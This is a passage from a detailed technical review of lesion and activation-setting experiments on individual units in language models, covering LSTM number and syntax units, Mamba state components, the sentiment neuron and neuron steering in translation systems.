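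A different choice of test sentences would have hidden the effect of one of the two units. On a test set that Linzen and colleagues had earlier assembled from a corpus, silencing unit 776 lowered accuracy by 18.6 points, while silencing unit 988 had no comparable effect. The set mixes many kinds of sentence, which dilutes any effect confined to one kind. Suppose silencing unit 988 lowers accuracy by 33 points when a plural noun follows a singular subject, as it does in the simplest such template, and has no effect elsewhere. Those sentences would have to make up about 30 per cent of the set for average accuracy to fall by 10 points. The templates revealed the effect because they isolated the sentences in which the model has to rely on the unit.

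### What the gates and weights add

A lesion shows that the model needs unit 988 for certain sentences, but a unit can be necessary without storing anything, like unit g in the earlier example. The evidence that units 776 and 988 store grammatical number also includes recordings of their gates. The gates follow the scheme described earlier, in which the input gate lets the number in at the subject and the forget gate preserves it until the verb. Unit 988 opens its input gate for singular subjects and unit 776 for plural ones, which matches the lesion results.

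The recordings depart from the scheme only at the word immediately after the subject, where the input gate is lower but not yet closed. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this delay helps with compound nouns, in which the second noun carries the number. In "the car doors open", for example, a gate that closed straight after "car" would leave the wrong number stored.

For each of the two units, the weights to singular verb forms in the readout are also clearly separate from the weights to plural forms, and their signs favour the correct form. The experimenters found no such separation in two arbitrary units they checked for comparison.

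They then looked for what controls when the number units store a number and when they discard it. They reasoned that some units must track the structure of the sentence, so they trained a linear model to predict from the hidden state how many phrases are still open at each word. The test material contained 4,033 word positions, chosen so that the number of open phrases did not simply increase with position in the sentence. The linear model explained 85 per cent of the variance, and a small group of units had unusually large weights.

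The cell state of one of these "syntax units", number 1150, rises from the subject to the main verb and drops abruptly afterwards, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes between them. Its weights to the forget gates of the two number units are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average for all connections into those units, and its weights to their input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which preserves the stored number. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes both the other way, and the number units can take in new information.

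The lesion evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. The sweep covered every unit, but the only lesion result that Lakretz and colleagues report for 1150 comes from silencing all the syntax units together. To check that the damage was specific to these units, they compared it with the damage from silencing 1,000 random sets of the same number of units. Silencing the syntax units was significantly worse than silencing random units for "the boy near the cars greets" (p < 0.001) and on the corpus sentences (p = 0.024), but the difference narrowly missed significance for "the boys near the car greet" (p = 0.052).

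If unit 1150 alone controlled the gates, silencing it should have done about as much harm as silencing a number unit. But only silencing either number unit, 776 or 988, consistently brought accuracy to around chance. Other units may send similar signals to the gates, or the gates may stay close to the right values without 1150's signal. A more direct test of unit 1150's role would have been to hold it positive after the verb and check whether the number units then failed to store the next subject's number.

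### The short-range units

Since the model still handled the simplest sentences after every single-unit lesion, Lakretz and colleagues suspected that it also stores number somewhere else. They trained another linear model to predict the subject's number from all the units except 776 and 988 at the moment the subject appears, then applied it to later words in sentences whose second noun had the opposite number. It worked for several words, but at the second noun its score fell to zero on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. It was systematically wrong there because the other units had switched to encoding the number of the latest noun.

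The experimenters identified ten such short-range units in the second layer, whose output weights separate singular from plural verb forms as those of the number units do. Silencing all ten together impaired agreement on the easier sentences more than silencing ten random units did. On every easier template, fewer than about ten of the 1,000 random lesions did as much damage (p < 0.01). Silencing the two number units along with these ten also gave a significant result.

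This redundancy is less symmetrical than in the network where h1 and h2 each held the same bit. The short-range units can replace the number units when the verb follows soon after the subject, but not when another noun comes between them, so single lesions reveal units 776 and 988 only on the harder sentences. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the number units almost always favour the right verb, even when the model gets it wrong, and suggested that the short-range units cause these errors by overriding the number units.

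### The same sweep in Italian and French

A result from one trained network might be an accident of its random starting weights. Lakretz and colleagues say they replicated their key findings with other starting weights and settings. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* tested this on a larger scale, with 20 Italian models of the same design. One came from Gulordava and colleagues, and the other 19 were new and differed from it only in their random starting weights.

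In the Gulordava model, unit 815 had the largest effect. Silencing it lowered accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent for plural subjects followed by a singular noun, and from 98 to 95 per cent for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. In each of the 20 models, at least one unit had a significant effect, but unlike in English, no single lesion reduced a model's accuracy to chance. The experimenters therefore silenced the highest-ranked units together. For plural subjects, average accuracy fell to chance after two units were silenced, and every model reached chance before a fourth unit was silenced. After ten, average accuracy was about 10 per cent, which means the models chose the singular verb about 90 per cent of the time.

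Because of this bias towards the singular, silencing a unit that represents both numbers can mainly impair performance on one of them. Recordings show that unit 815 represents both, with positive values for plural and negative values for singular. Silencing it removes both signals, and the rest of the network defaults to the singular, which is correct for singular subjects. The damage is therefore far greater for plural subjects, so 815 would look like a plural unit from the lesion results alone. In the English model, a single default can't explain both results, because silencing 776 and silencing 988 cause errors in opposite directions.

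Both types of unit turned up repeatedly. In 19 of the 20 models, the top unit stored number across the second noun. In seven of these, it used positive values for one number and negative values for the other, as unit 815 does, while in the rest it responded to only one number. The lower-ranked units were less reliable. In the Gulordava model, the second-ranked unit was more vulnerable to interference, and the third showed no clear long-range storage.

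The same experiment with grammatical gender gave a similar result. Italian adjectives agree with the subject in gender, so the model has to retain the subject's gender across another noun. With the three highest-ranked units silenced, average accuracy fell to 56 per cent for masculine subjects followed by a feminine noun and 52 per cent for feminine subjects followed by a masculine noun. In the number experiment, accuracy had dropped below chance in a way that suggested a default, but this did not happen with gender.

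Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, silenced each unit in turn in eight French models. They tested whether adjectives and past participles agreed with a noun when up to 11 words separated them. Some sentences also contained an interfering noun, one with a different gender or number. Silencing a single unit lowered accuracy by more than 40 per cent in some constructions with an interfering noun. In the model they describe most fully, three units were important. Unit 1098 affected gender agreement generally, and unit 870 affected it for plural nouns. Silencing unit 958 affected agreement in sentences with interfering nouns and at longer distances, so the researchers regard it as a syntax unit.

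Feminine agreement suffered much more than masculine. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that masculine is the default, which the model encodes implicitly in its weights, while feminine needs an active signal. They add that the encoding of masculine may instead be more redundant or diffuse. These lesions can't separate the two explanations, since agreement with masculine nouns would survive in either case. Silencing several units together, as in the Italian experiments, could separate them. If masculine is the default, silencing more and more gender units should push accuracy on feminine nouns below chance. If masculine is merely encoded more redundantly, agreement with masculine nouns should eventually start to fail too.

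It is unclear how many units matter in French. The abstract gives one to five per model, the main text gives two or three, and the list of units for the eight models contains one to three for each. This is partly because the count depends on the sentences used. The plots for the best-described model mark ten different units as significant in at least one construction.

The count also depends on the criterion for significance. Sukumaran and colleagues treat a lesion as significant if the resulting accuracy is more than three standard deviations below the average of all the single lesions (a z-score below −3). If the effects followed a normal distribution, one or two of 1,300 units would meet this criterion by chance in every construction. A drop of 40 per cent is clearly larger than chance would produce, but small drops near the threshold deserve less trust.

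A z-score also measures how unusual a lesion's effect is, rather than how large it is. Silencing the Italian unit 815 lowered accuracy by 3 points with singular subjects (z = −30.1) and by 19 points with plural subjects (z = −27.1). The smaller drop has the more extreme z-score only because the other lesions changed accuracy even less on sentences with singular subjects.

### One store and two subjects

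If so few units carry grammatical number over a distance, a model should have trouble keeping track of the number of two subjects at once. The Italian experimenters tested this with sentences such as "the boys that the farmer near the fathers watches know the daughters". The outer subject, "boys", must agree with "know", while the inner subject, "farmer", must agree with "watches" despite the plural "fathers" between them. The experimenters predicted that the number of "boys" would occupy the long-range units, so the model would fail at "watches".

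Recordings supported the prediction. Unit 815 held the number of the outer subject until its verb, regardless of the inner subject. When the two subjects had different numbers, the Gulordava model did worse than chance on the inner verb, which suggests that it was applying the outer subject's number there. It did better than chance when the inner verb directly followed its subject, presumably because the short-range units could handle that case. The model also made almost no errors when the two subjects came one after the other, as in "the son says that the friend near the boy knows", since the unit had time to reset.

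These results follow from the lesion study, but they come from an intact model. The experimenters tested lesioned models only on sentences with one subject and verb to match. Silencing unit 815 on the nested sentences would have shown whether it causes the errors. If it does, accuracy on the inner verb should rise towards chance once the unit no longer supplies the wrong grammatical number.

The researchers then gave nested sentences to 61 native speakers of Italian, all psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca. Each read 540 sentences, one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences were correct, a third had a verb with the wrong number, and a third were fillers, some with other kinds of errors. The researchers counted the errors in verb number that participants missed.

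People also found the inner verb harder, even though the outer verb is further from its subject. Having one singular and one plural subject added more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one, both when the inner verb came immediately after its subject (p = 0.02) and when another noun stood between them (p = 0.008). But where the model fell below chance, people stayed slightly above it (p = 0.028). Putting another noun between the inner subject and its verb significantly increased the number of added errors for the model but not for people.

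The comparison is inexact because the model has to predict a verb, while the participants judged one they were shown. The researchers suggest that people may be able to hold two numbers where the model can hold one, and would fail at three. The difference would then be only one of quantity. But people may instead do something else entirely, and the error rates can't rule that out.

### Tracing number through time

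All these lesions hold a unit at zero throughout the sentence, so they can't show when the unit matters. Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, studied the same English model and template sentences, but they traced the subject's grammatical number from word to word. They subtracted the score of the wrong verb form from that of the correct one and examined how this difference depends on the subject's number.

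To vary the number alone, they built an artificial noun halfway between the singular and plural versions of the subject, and moved gradually from it to the real noun. They then broke the response down into paths. A path is a chain of gates and states leading from the subject to the verb, and its influence is the product of the sensitivities along the chain:

influence of a path = (∂n₁/∂n₀) · (∂n₂/∂n₁) · … · (∂q/∂n_k)

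Here n₀ is the input, n₁ to n_k are the gates and states along the path, and q is the difference between the two scores. Averaging over the gradual change and adding up all the paths gives the subject's full influence. A simple sentence has 16 paths between whole gates and states, and one with a second noun has 6,946.

The same path carried the most influence in every type of sentence. The subject's number enters the first layer's cell state, passes to the second layer and then stays in that layer's cell state until the verb. When Lu and colleagues divided the influence of that last stretch among the layer's 650 units, units 776 and 988 stood out. Since the method doesn't set any unit to zero, this is good independent support for the lesion results.

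But Lu and colleagues dispute two of the conclusions Lakretz and colleagues drew. They found that both units matter for both singular and plural subjects, and suggest that the division into a singular unit and a plural unit may come from treating zero as the neutral value. An invented example shows how both findings could hold. Suppose a unit is at −0.8 for singular subjects and at 0 for plural ones. Setting it to zero changes its value only for singular subjects, so the lesion impairs performance only on those. If the midpoint, −0.4, is treated as neutral instead, the unit is 0.4 from neutral in both cases. The readout can use the unit's value of 0 to identify plural subjects as well as its value of −0.8 to identify singular ones.

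Their other objection is that 776 and 988 are the only important units even in the simplest sentences, so they are not just long-range units. Their figures don't support a claim this strong. The main path carries 47 per cent of the positive influence in simple sentences with a singular subject and 33 per cent with a plural one. They divided only this path among individual units, so other units could be carrying much of the rest. If 776 and 988 were the only important units, it would also be hard to explain why silencing the ten short-range units impairs exactly these sentences. The two units may well contribute to simple sentences, though, because silencing a unit can shrink the difference between the scores without reversing the answer.

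The credit this method assigns also depends on the choice of neutral value. In the earlier network with the capped readout, either unit alone was enough to bring the output to its cap, so silencing one changed nothing. If the bit rises gradually from 0 to 1, the output climbs during the first half and then stays at its cap. Each unit gets credit for half of the total change, so the method detects redundancy that silencing a single unit misses. If the bit starts from 0.5 instead, the output is already at its cap, and neither unit gets any credit.

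Lu and colleagues also replaced gate values with their averages, which avoids the problem of setting them to zero. When they cut off the path from the subject, accuracy on sentences with a second noun fell from 87 to 51 per cent. When they kept that path but replaced nearly everything else with averages, accuracy was 70 per cent. Cutting off the path from the second noun raised accuracy from 87 to 93 per cent, and from 74 to 94 per cent when a plural noun followed a singular subject.

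They conclude that the second noun misleads the model through the same main path as the subject. The intervention can't distinguish this explanation from the suggestion that the short-range units cause the errors, because it replaces the candidate values of all the units in both layers at the second noun, which also stops the short-range units from picking up the wrong number. Blocking the second noun's input to units 776 and 988 alone, and then to the ten short-range units alone, would separate the two explanations.

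### Mamba and individual state components

Transformers look back over all the earlier words at every step. Mamba is a recent alternative that carries a recurrent state forward, as an LSTM does. Each of its layers has many channels, and each channel has its own small set of state components. With n as the number of the component, a channel follows

h(n,t) = a(n,t)·h(n,t−1) + b(n,t)·x(t)

y(t) = the sum over n of c(n,t)·h(n,t)

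where x is the channel's input and y its output, leaving aside a term that passes the input straight through. The network computes a, b and c afresh from the input at each step, so they act much like gates. Silencing component n means setting its a, b, c and h to zero. *PerfMamba* (2025) describes this operation as a way to make Mamba smaller and faster.

Such a lesion is easier to analyse than one in an LSTM, where every unit's value feeds into the gates of the others at the next step, so the damage spreads. In the equations above, no component appears in the update of another, so silencing one leaves the rest of its channel unchanged and removes only its own term from the output.

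Bhattacharya (2026), in *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, uses this to calculate the effect of removing any set of components without a new run for each. Let y(n,t) be component n's term in the output. For every pair of components i and j, one multiplies their terms at each step of a stretch of text and adds up the products:

G(i,j) = the sum over t of y(i,t)·y(j,t)

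The squared error from removing a set of components is the sum of G(i,j) over all i and j in the set. If two components each contribute 1 at a single step, removing one gives a squared error of 1 and removing both gives 4. If they contribute 1 and −1, removing both gives 0. This formula can be used to calculate the effect of removing combinations, which were too numerous to test in the LSTM, but only within one channel and only on that channel's output. The effect on the predicted word still depends on the layers above.

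In models with up to 7 billion parameters, the components that carry the signal change with the text. In the layers where this matters most, choosing for each stretch of text which components to keep roughly halves the error compared with a fixed choice. With half the components removed in this way, the models predict text as well as they do intact. Bhattacharya points out that the components are selected using the same text the models are then tested on, so this is an upper limit and not a practical method. For lesion studies, these results mean that a component that seems dispensable on one text may matter on another.

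Individual lesions are less selective in the later version, Mamba-2, which arranges its channels in larger blocks called heads. *GHOST* (2026) reports that removing one state component in Mamba-2 affects all the heads in a group.

Lesion experiments meant to explain Mamba's behaviour have tended to select channels individually but silence them together. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (2025) scores each channel on how long it retains information, then disables the forget gates of the highest-scoring channels in three layers, which affects recall of the first item in a sequence. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) ranks channels by their apparent role in copying earlier text. Silencing the top 5 or 10 per cent reduced recall more than silencing the same number of random channels.

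Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, show why such a result reveals little about any one member of the group. They selected the heads in Mamba-2 that respond most specifically to the marker at the start of a text. The largest model retrieved a fact from a long passage in all 30 trials when intact, in none with these heads silenced, and in all 30 with the same number of random heads silenced. They then selected a second set of 254 heads by overall strength of response. Only 13 of these were in the first set, yet silencing the second set impaired prediction just after the marker at least as much as silencing the first.

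The shared heads did not account for all of this. Jiang and Zhang also silenced only the unshared heads in each set, testing two kinds of prediction in two models. In every case, silencing the unshared heads of at least one set still had a clear effect, though which set varied with the model and the kind of prediction. If they had stopped after finding the first set, they could easily have mistaken it for the only part of the network that makes the prediction.

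## Setting a unit to a chosen value in text generators

Researchers have also excited single units in networks that generate text, to see whether the feature a unit tracks then appears in the output. The best-known case is a unit that tracks whether a product review is favourable.

### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network has one layer of 4,096 units and is a multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the weights from one hidden state to the next depend on the input character. They gave it no labels for positive or negative reviews.

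To find out what the network had learned, they ran it over labelled reviews, took the cell state after the last character, and trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the state's 4,096 values. The classifier relied on surprisingly few units. On film reviews from IMDB, the final values of one of these units formed two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all the units.

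Radford and colleagues took the small gap to suggest that this one number holds almost all of the network's information about sentiment. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) made the same claim to a wider audience. But adding the other units to the classifier would improve accuracy just as little if they all held copies of this information, so the small gap doesn't show that they lack it.

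The researchers then had the network generate text, which a language model does by choosing a character, taking it as the next input and repeating the process. At every step they held the sentiment unit at 1 or at −1. The output included "Best hammock ever!" with the unit at 1 and "A waste of time and money." with it at −1. OpenAI described the unit as a "direct dial" for sentiment.

Radford and colleagues printed five random samples for each setting, but they did not report how often the text matched the setting or include samples from the undisturbed network. The negative samples are more informative because the training data contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews, so the undisturbed network would presumably write mostly positive reviews anyway. All five negative samples contain something negative, but one opens with "Great little item" and another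 with "great product but no seller". The researchers suggest that the bias in the training data may explain such lapses.

Papers still often used sets of examples as evidence. *LM-Debugger* (2022) switched on internal vectors of the transformer GPT-2 that promote positive or negative words, and printed the model's continuations of restaurant and shop reviews. Every printed example had the intended sentiment, but a table of examples can't show how often the method works.

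In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) measured how well generated reviews kept the sentiment of the originals when the sentiment unit was forced to a fixed value. This appears to be the only published measurement of its kind. They used a multiplicative LSTM with 4,096 units to generate 20 new reviews from each of 1,000 real Amazon reviews and 1,000 real Yelp reviews, with and without forcing the unit to 1 or −1. A separate classifier, which labels real reviews correctly about 96 per cent of the time, judged whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original.

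For Amazon, the override raised the proportion that matched from 63.2 to 70.7 per cent. For Yelp, it fell from 71.0 to 70.1 per cent, a difference smaller than the standard errors. A reliable override should have brought both proportions much closer to the classifier's limit, especially since it pushed in the direction that the original review already favoured. The classifier may be less accurate on generated text than on real reviews, which could account for part of the shortfall. Even so, the effect appears much weaker in these figures than in the printed samples.

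A version of *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* submitted to a 2018 conference reports a second network that differed only in how the researchers parameterised its weights. Its best single unit reached 92.42 per cent accuracy on the IMDB reviews, so the sentiment unit is not an accident of one training run.

### Deleting the unit and training a new classifier

Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested whether a classifier needs the sentiment unit. They used the network that Radford and colleagues had released. For each of four datasets, they trained one classifier on all the units, one on all except the sentiment unit, and one on the sentiment unit alone. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank and MR contain short extracts from film reviews, CR contains customer reviews of products, and IMDB contains full-length film reviews. The table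 gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Units available to the classifier | Treebank | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the sentiment unit never lowers accuracy by more than 0.66 points. On the treebank, accuracy rises by 0.11 points, which would be about two sentences in a test set of 2,000. That is too small a change to support Donnelly and Roegiest's suggestion that the unit may hinder the classifier there.

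They also deleted each of the other units in turn, training a new classifier each time. The best of these deletions raised accuracy on the treebank to 92.15 per cent, and the deleted unit was barely better than chance when used alone. The best of more than 4,000 results probably looks good partly by luck.

Donnelly and Roegiest also trained classifiers on 1,000 random sets of 100 units. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit alone, whose score fell in the lower tail of the distribution. A random set of 100 has only about a 1 in 40 chance of including the sentiment unit, so nearly all of the classifiers must have relied on other units. In another test, the researchers removed units one at a time, starting with those the full classifier weighted most heavily. Accuracy stayed above that of the sentiment unit until only about 100 units were left.

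Donnelly and Roegiest conclude that the sentiment unit does not contain "all or most" of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment. They are right about "all", but their table doesn't support "most". If guessing scores 50 per cent, the sentiment unit alone achieves over nine-tenths of the full classifier's improvement over guessing, even on the treebank, where it does worst relative to the full classifier. Their results do establish that the same information is also available in many other places.

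Research on smaller networks offers one reason why sentiment might be spread across many units. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) describes networks trained directly on sentiment, in which the running total of good and bad words corresponds to a position along a line in the space of hidden states. Unless the line lies exactly along the axis of one unit, the values of many units change as the sentiment changes. A network trained to predict characters may work differently, but a similar arrangement would let a classifier recover sentiment from almost any large enough sample of units.

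### Information that is available and information that is used

Overwriting the unit seemed to control the text, yet deleting it made almost no difference. These results are compatible because the deletion study trained a new classifier after each deletion, so it measured where information about sentiment is available. The generated samples depend instead on the network's own readout, whose weights were fixed before the unit was overwritten.

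A small invented network shows how both results can hold. Let s be 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. One unit stores s and another stores a faint copy of it:

h1 = s

h2 = 0.1·s

y = 2·h1 + 2·h2 + 0.5

A positive output y makes the network write praise, and a negative output makes it write complaints. The constant 0.5 stands for the bias towards positive reviews in the training data. Without intervention, the output is 2.7 for a positive review and −1.7 for a negative one.

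Forcing h1 to 1 during a negative review raises the output to 2.3, so the network writes praise. Setting h1 to 0 gives 0.7 for a positive review and 0.3 for a negative one, so the network writes praise in both cases. But a new classifier trained on h2 alone classifies every review correctly, because it can give the faint copy in h2 as large a weight as it needs. So h1 is sufficient and necessary for the network's output, but a deletion study with retraining would show that removing h1 makes no difference.

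The deletion study also left the sentiment unit in place while the network read the review. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit's value only afterward, from the list they gave the classifier. At every earlier character, the unit had been passing its value to the other 4,095 units, so some of the information that the classifier found in those units may have come from the sentiment unit. In the earlier relay example, where b copies a, deleting a from the final list would still leave the copy in b.

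A probe can recover information that the network never uses. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests directly whether a model uses a property, by removing that property from the model's internal representation and measuring how its predictions change.

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found a similar mismatch in M-BERT, a multilingual transformer. They compared three ways of ranking neurons by relevance to grammatical properties such as tense. One ranking gave probes the best accuracy when they could use only a few neurons, but its top neurons were the least effective at changing the model's output. A ranking based on the difference between average values was usually worse for probing and better for changing the output. Researchers who choose units by how well a classifier can read them may therefore miss the ones that most affect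 the output.

### The lesion that would settle it

An experimenter could test whether the network depends on its sentiment unit by holding the unit at zero while the network reads the opening of a review and continues it. All the weights, including those of the readout, would stay unchanged. The experimenter would then use a separate classifier to check whether the continuations still match the sentiment of the openings. The network's probabilities for the next characters would give a finer measure, particularly where an opinion is about to follow, as after "the quality is".

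If the network still continued bad reviews with complaints after the sentiment unit was silenced, other units would have to be supplying the sentiment, and the silenced unit would not be necessary. If the network drifted towards praise however the review began, the unit would be necessary for keeping a negative review negative, even though a retrained classifier can work without it. Repeating the test on randomly chosen units would show how much of the effect comes from silencing any unit.

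Zero might not be the best replacement value. The unit's final values on IMDB reviews fall into two clusters, so it seldom ends a review at a value between them. The experimenter could also try the unit's average over factual passages that express no opinion.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment on the sentiment unit. The nearest work on an LSTM is *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, which lesioned groups of units. Besides the group described earlier, it lesioned a set of "controller" units, which lowered the probability of the correct word more than lesioning random units did. This tests whether the network uses the group as a whole, not what a single unit contributes, and the group has no known connection with sentiment.

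The closest example for single units comes from a transformer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) replaced a neuron's activation with its average on random text and recorded the model's predictions. For the most influential neuron, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell by up to 20 per cent. The neuron had apparently lowered the model's confidence. The same procedure would work for the sentiment unit, with the sentiment of the text measured instead of entropy.

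*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), a study of emotion in a current language model, zeroed the highest-ranked neurons in every layer. Zeroing two to four neurons per layer sharply lowered a score for the target emotion, and zeroing up to 128 lowered it only slightly more. The score measures how strongly the model's internal activity points in an "emotion direction", so the result doesn't show how zeroing these neurons would change the text.

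Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) measured models' own answers in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, using two small transformers (Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters) and directions that combine many units. A probe that used only eight emotion scores labelled tweets as positive or negative with 88.66 per cent accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70 per cent in the larger.

The researchers then removed the emotion directions while the models classified tweets. This lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 points more than removing random directions did, with the size of the change matched. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was only 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. So a probe can detect sentiment well from directions that contribute only modestly to the model's own answers. We don't know whether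 the same is true of the LSTM's sentiment unit.

### Changing tense, number and gender in translations

In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) counted how often setting a unit to a chosen value had the intended effect. Their systems translate from English with two recurrent networks. The encoder, an LSTM with two layers of 500 units, reads the English sentence, and the decoder generates the translation using the encoder's hidden states.

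They first ranked the encoder's units by how closely each one matched a unit in another independently trained model, assuming that different models would learn the same important features. Zeroing the top 50 units lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with only 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50. The top units therefore matter to translation, but what each one represents can't be determined from an overall quality score. Many of them tracked a word's position in the sentence.

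To control a property such as tense, the researchers looked for the units that best predicted the tense of the translated word. They let the encoder read the whole sentence as usual, then overwrote the chosen units at the word in question before the decoder began. The forced value was

α = μ1 + β·(μ1 − μ2)

where μ1 and μ2 are the unit's average values for the two versions of the property, such as past and present. The number β sets how far the forced value lies from those averages. The override came after the encoder had finished, so it could not spread through the encoder's recurrence. It tests what the decoder does with the unit's value, whereas Radford and colleagues changed a unit inside the network that was writing the text.

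The table gives the best success rates for translation from English into Spanish. A change counted as successful if the translated word had the intended tense, number or gender.

| Property | Units forced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tense, past to present | 1 | 67% |
| Tense, present to past | 1 | 49% |
| Number | 5 | 37% |
| Gender | 5 | 21% |

Overall translation quality fell by about 2 BLEU points at the best success rate for tense. Forcing more than five units did not improve the results for number or gender. Bau and colleagues suspect that the encoder spreads these properties over more units than it uses for tense. That would explain the low success rates, but so would a poor choice of units or values.

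In the tense experiment, 820 of 1,225 past-tense words became present and only 85 stayed in the past. Another 311, about a quarter, no longer corresponded to any word with a tense, and the remaining 9 corresponded to both tenses. In the other direction, 42 per cent of 3,235 present-tense words lost their tense. Bau and colleagues call this a partial success, but it could also mean that the override disrupted the translation of the verb without producing the other tense. It is hard to tell how many of these cases the override caused without the same count for undisturbed translations.

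Individual translations show that the forced value matters. For "the interested parties", setting a grammatical-number unit to 0.125 produced "La parte interesada", a correct singular. Setting it to 0.5 produced "Gran útil", roughly "great useful", which is singular but nonsense. A test that checked only for a singular would count both as successes. Bau and colleagues say they picked these examples by hand.

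### What a unit can do and what it normally does

The translation experiments show what excitation adds to lesioning. A drop in translation quality could result from silencing any unit the decoder needs, so it doesn't show what the unit does. If exciting a unit turns a past-tense verb into a present-tense one, the unit influences tense in particular. Excitation can also reveal the influence of a unit whose loss other units would make up for, as they would for any unit in the network with the capped readout.

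The experimenter may force a unit to a value that it never takes by itself. The output of an LSTM unit always lies between −1 and 1, but Bau and colleagues set the tense unit to 10 for Arabic, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese to change the tense of an example sentence. They explain the extreme value for Chinese by pointing out that Chinese verbs don't usually mark tense. Their formula can easily produce values outside this range. For example, if a unit's averages are 0.3 and −0.2, setting β to 2 gives 1.3.

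Setting a unit far outside its normal range can give a misleading picture of what it does. Suppose a unit normally stays between −0.1 and 0.1, and the readout multiplies its value by 0.5 to get its contribution to the log-odds of present over past. The unit then contributes at most 0.05 in either direction, which changes the odds by about 5 per cent. Setting it to −50 would make its contribution −25 and change the odds by a factor of about 70 billion. The unit would appear to control the network's choice of tense, although it hardly affects that choice in normal use.

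Some changes do not need an extreme value. In the Spanish example, setting the tense unit to 0 was enough to turn "supported" into the present tense. A lesion also sets a unit to 0, so here silencing the unit had the effect that the researchers sought by exciting it.

The choice of value also affects the comparison between lesions and excitation. Antverg and Belinkov selected 50 neurons in M-BERT that respond to grammatical gender in Spanish. When they set all 50 to zero, the model got 1 per cent of words wrong, and none of the errors was the right word in the wrong gender. When they shifted the same neurons' values towards the other gender, the model got 49 per cent wrong, and in 37 per cent of all cases it gave the right word in the wrong gender. They conclude that zeroing is ineffective and that shifting the values reveals which neurons the model uses.

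That conclusion needs a qualification because the pushes were large. The researchers moved the highest-ranked neuron by eight times the difference between its average values for the two genders, and the others by smaller multiples. If the highest-ranked neuron started at its masculine average, it could end up seven such differences beyond its feminine average. Weaker pushes changed fewer words in the intended way. The experiment shows that pushing these neurons can change a word's gender, but not how much they contribute to gender at their usual values. The failed lesion suggests that other neurons can supply the same information.

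Radford and colleagues kept their sentiment unit within its range, though an LSTM's hidden value can only approach 1 and −1, not reach them. Holding the unit at one value was less natural, because the undisturbed unit changes from character to character, with large shifts at the ends of phrases and sentences. The rest of the hidden state also depends heavily on the latest words. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every treebank test example, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent. A unit held at −1 throughout can't change with the text, and its value may conflict with those of other units that carry sentiment. The readout then receives a combination of values that may never have occurred in training.

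A fairer test would set the unit to values it normally takes. An experimenter could record the sentiment unit while the network reads a scathing review, then replay those values, step by step, while the network continues a favourable one. This would be activation patching applied to one unit over time. Scaling the unit's activity, as in Hawes and Nolan's navigation network, is another option, though a large factor can still push a unit out of its usual range. Even with replay, the combination of values across units would be artificial, because the other units would still be responding to the favourable text. But if the continuation turned negative, the experiment would show that the unit can change the sentiment of the text at values within its normal range. The missing lesion experiment would still be needed to test whether the network depends on the unit to do this.

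## Lesioning units singly and in combination in small systems

In 2001, researchers published a kind of test that has still not been done on the sentiment unit. They used recurrent networks with a few dozen units, small enough to work out in detail what a unit was doing and to lesion many combinations of units as well as single ones.

### A unit that switches between two kinds of behaviour

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, studied simulated agents that search for food on a 30-by-30 grid. Thirty food items lie in a 10-by-10 zone in one corner, and 250 poison items are scattered over the whole grid. An agent lives for 150 time steps. Its fitness is the amount of food it eats minus the amount of poison it eats, divided by 30, so a perfect score is 1.

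The task is hard because the agent senses little. It can detect an item in its own cell or in the three cells ahead, but it can't tell food from poison until it is standing on the item. Some agents also have a position sensor that gives their coordinates. Eating takes a step, during which the agent can't move.

A fully recurrent network of 15 to 50 units controls each agent. Every unit except the sensory inputs has a value of 0 or 1 and receives the values of all the others. Four units drive the agent's movements. The researchers evolved the weights instead of training them. In each generation of 100 agents, the fitter ones were more likely to reproduce, and their offspring inherited a mixture of their weights with small random changes. This continued for 10,000 to 30,000 generations.

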